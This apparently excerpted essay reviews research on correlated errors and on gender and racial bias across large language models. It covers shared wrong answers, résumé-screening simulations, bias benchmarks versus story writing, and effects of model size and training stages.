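*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. On 14,042 exam questions with four options each, pairs drawn from 71 models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choices among the three wrong answers would match a third of the time. On a leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, pairs matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

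Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same basic design. But accurate models tended to make the same mistakes even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

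Random guessing is a low bar, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose one wrong option attracts 75% of mistakes and the other two 12.5% each. Two models that had nothing else in common would then agree with this probability:

0.75² + 0.125² + 0.125² = 0.59

That is almost the observed rate. Faulty questions can also make models agree. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at questions that all 37 of its models had answered "incorrectly", and found that in some cases they agreed because the test was flawed.

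Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched jobs, then simulated employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer instead used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable for the job, so error doesn't account for the whole difference. But an applicant whom one model underrates can't count on another model to rate them more fairly.

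None of these tests measured bias against women or Black people. *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* (2026) comes closer, as it had six models judge people from 34 regions. The models ranked competence very similarly, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.94, but GLM-5.2 differed sharply from the other five on decisions about education.

Models also share habits in creative writing. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. They nevertheless argue that published evidence has not established that models are generally alike. Time was one of the least varied of their 12 topics, and the study they re-examined had no human answers to compare with the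 models', so people might mostly choose a river too.

Correlated errors are better seen as a sign of shared causes than as a cause. Two models may both write a nurse as a woman because they were trained on similar text, because one was trained on the other's output, or because most people would do the same. We can't tell which explanation is right from their agreement alone.

### Passing the famous tests

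Models can also share a pattern because their developers correct the same few biases and miss the same others. Finkley and colleagues suspect this explains the pattern in the animal stories. Stanford University (2025), summarizing research by Guilbeault and colleagues, reports a similar complaint that companies rely too much on simplistic filtering. A company that checks only one trait at a time can easily miss a bias that depends on both age and sex.

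Test results support part of this explanation. *StereoTales* cites a score of 99.7% for Claude Opus on BBQ, a well-known test of whether models answer questions with stereotypes, but every model in the study's own test wrote stories containing harmful stereotypes. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared bias across tasks in models that accept both images and text. The average bias score was 27.23 in stories, 4.67 in explanations of terms and 1.48 in exam-style questions. GPT-5, the strongest model tested, still scored 14.53 for gender and 16.80 for race in stories.

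These contrasts do not prove that developers trained for the tests, because a multiple-choice question has an obviously safe answer, while a story requires many choices about people. Having a test in its training data also doesn't guarantee that a model will score well on it. Kotek and colleagues cite an analysis of WinoBias, a public set of sentences about jobs and pronouns that was probably in GPT-4's training data. GPT-4 still got 26% of the questions wrong when the right answer went against a stereotype, compared with 8% when it matched one.

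Selective correction could explain why a bias survives in one kind of text and not in another, but not why the uncorrected stories favour male animals in the first place. The training text is still the better explanation for that.

### Are larger models less biased?

In the seven-model news study, bias fell steeply and then levelled off as the GPT models got larger. Almost nine-tenths of the improvement in the gender score for words between GPT-2 and GPT-3-davinci had already occurred by GPT-3-curie, although davinci was at least 13 times as large as curie. The race scores changed in a similar way. GPT-2 was also older and wrote less coherent articles, so the steep fall may be partly due to better writing in general.

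Newer studies have mixed results on whether larger models are less biased. In *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation*, larger open models had more racial bias in their stories (correlation of 0.72), but size was hardly related to gender bias (−0.18). *Edu-MMBias* (2026), which also tested models that accept images, found that bias fell with size in the LLaVA family, while in the Qwen3-VL family it rose with size up to 8 billion parameters but was lower at 32 billion. *EsBBQ and CaBBQ* (2025), which adapted BBQ to Spanish and Catalan, found that bias generally increased with size.

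Some of the disagreement comes from how the question is asked. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) ran five tests in two ways. When the models compared groups directly, gaps by gender and by race grew with model size in three of the five tests, with correlations from 0.63 to 0.84. When the models judged each group separately, only one of the ten correlations was statistically significant, and three were negative.

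Small models can also look fair because they perform badly. A model that understood nothing and guessed would choose women and men equally often and score as perfectly unbiased. A larger model understands the question and can apply the stereotypes it has learned more consistently. *EsBBQ and CaBBQ* therefore warns that low bias scores in small models do not mean they are free of bias. Choosing a larger model is thus not a dependable way to get fairer text. Results from the four first-generation LLaMA models support this, since their pronouns were almost equally skewed at every size.

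### What a single cause can't explain

The bias probably doesn't all come from one shared cause, which should make models from different companies differ in the strength of their bias but not its direction. Bolzoni and Capraro found that, on the same phrases, Mistral Small 4 leaned towards girls and Gemini 3.1 Pro towards boys. Two OpenAI models also differed greatly in how often they made animals male.

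Some differences in bias between models may be due to chance. Yahia and colleagues compared ten models that differed only in the random numbers used to start and run their training. Overall bias on one test varied by just 3.9 percentage points, but bias about physical appearance varied by 19.4. A company that trains one model can't know whether another run would have produced a different bias.

The rest makes more sense if the jobs a model links with women are separated from the number of women it writes about. Gadhia and colleagues used a statistical model that does this:

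log-odds of a female character = effect of the job + effect of the training stage + other effects

They estimated, for example, that the odds of a female character were 8.21 times as high for a secretary as for an artist, but only 0.006 times as high for a carpenter. The table applies their estimates to an imaginary base model that makes 60% of artists women:

| Job | Women, base model | Women, after all later training |
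|---|---|---|
| Secretary | 92% | 97% |
| Artist | 60% | 82% |
| Engineer | 26% | 52% |
| Carpenter | 1% | 3% |

Engineers go from mostly men to mostly women, but the order of the jobs stays the same. The formula guarantees this, because it multiplies the odds for every job by the same number. The researchers' actual results were similar, with the most male-dominated jobs still the least likely to have a female character.

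This distinction also explains why two studies seem to disagree about later training. Yahia and colleagues tested which stereotypes a model rates as likely and conclude that later training barely changes its overall bias. Gadhia and colleagues counted the people a model wrote about and found that later training roughly tripled the odds of a female character. A developer can change the count considerably while leaving the stereotypes in place. Companies that make different choices at this stage could then produce models biased in opposite directions, even if their base models were similar.

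Shared training text is a plausible explanation for the news results on Black people, since the Black share fell even in base models from different developers. But neither OLMo study examined Black characters. When the developers left Reddit out of one of the 25 mixtures, gender bias fell on both of Yahia and colleagues' tests, while racial bias rose on one and fell on the other. Changing the training text in a way that reduces bias against women may therefore do little to reduce bias against Black people.

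### What outsiders can and can't check

Because companies keep their training data private, outsiders can't measure how much of it OpenAI's and Google's models share, or how much of it other models wrote. They also can't see which answers raters preferred, or whether a developer trained a model on a test it later passed. They can compare the finished models, but any of these factors could explain why the models write similar stories.

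Researchers can test some of the explanations with fully open models. With OLMo, they can count who appears in the training text, examine the model at each stage of training, and train small versions with one source removed. They could count how often names common among Black Americans belong to a doctor or a patient in Dolma, OLMo's training text, and compare that with the stories OLMo writes before and after each stage. They could also train two copies, one with chatbot-written text and one without, to see whether such text makes newer models write about more women.

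The results may not apply to ChatGPT or Claude. Gadhia and colleagues studied one model with 7 billion parameters, and the 25 models trained on different text had about 1 billion each. Commercial models are probably much larger, and their developers may use training methods that no open model uses.
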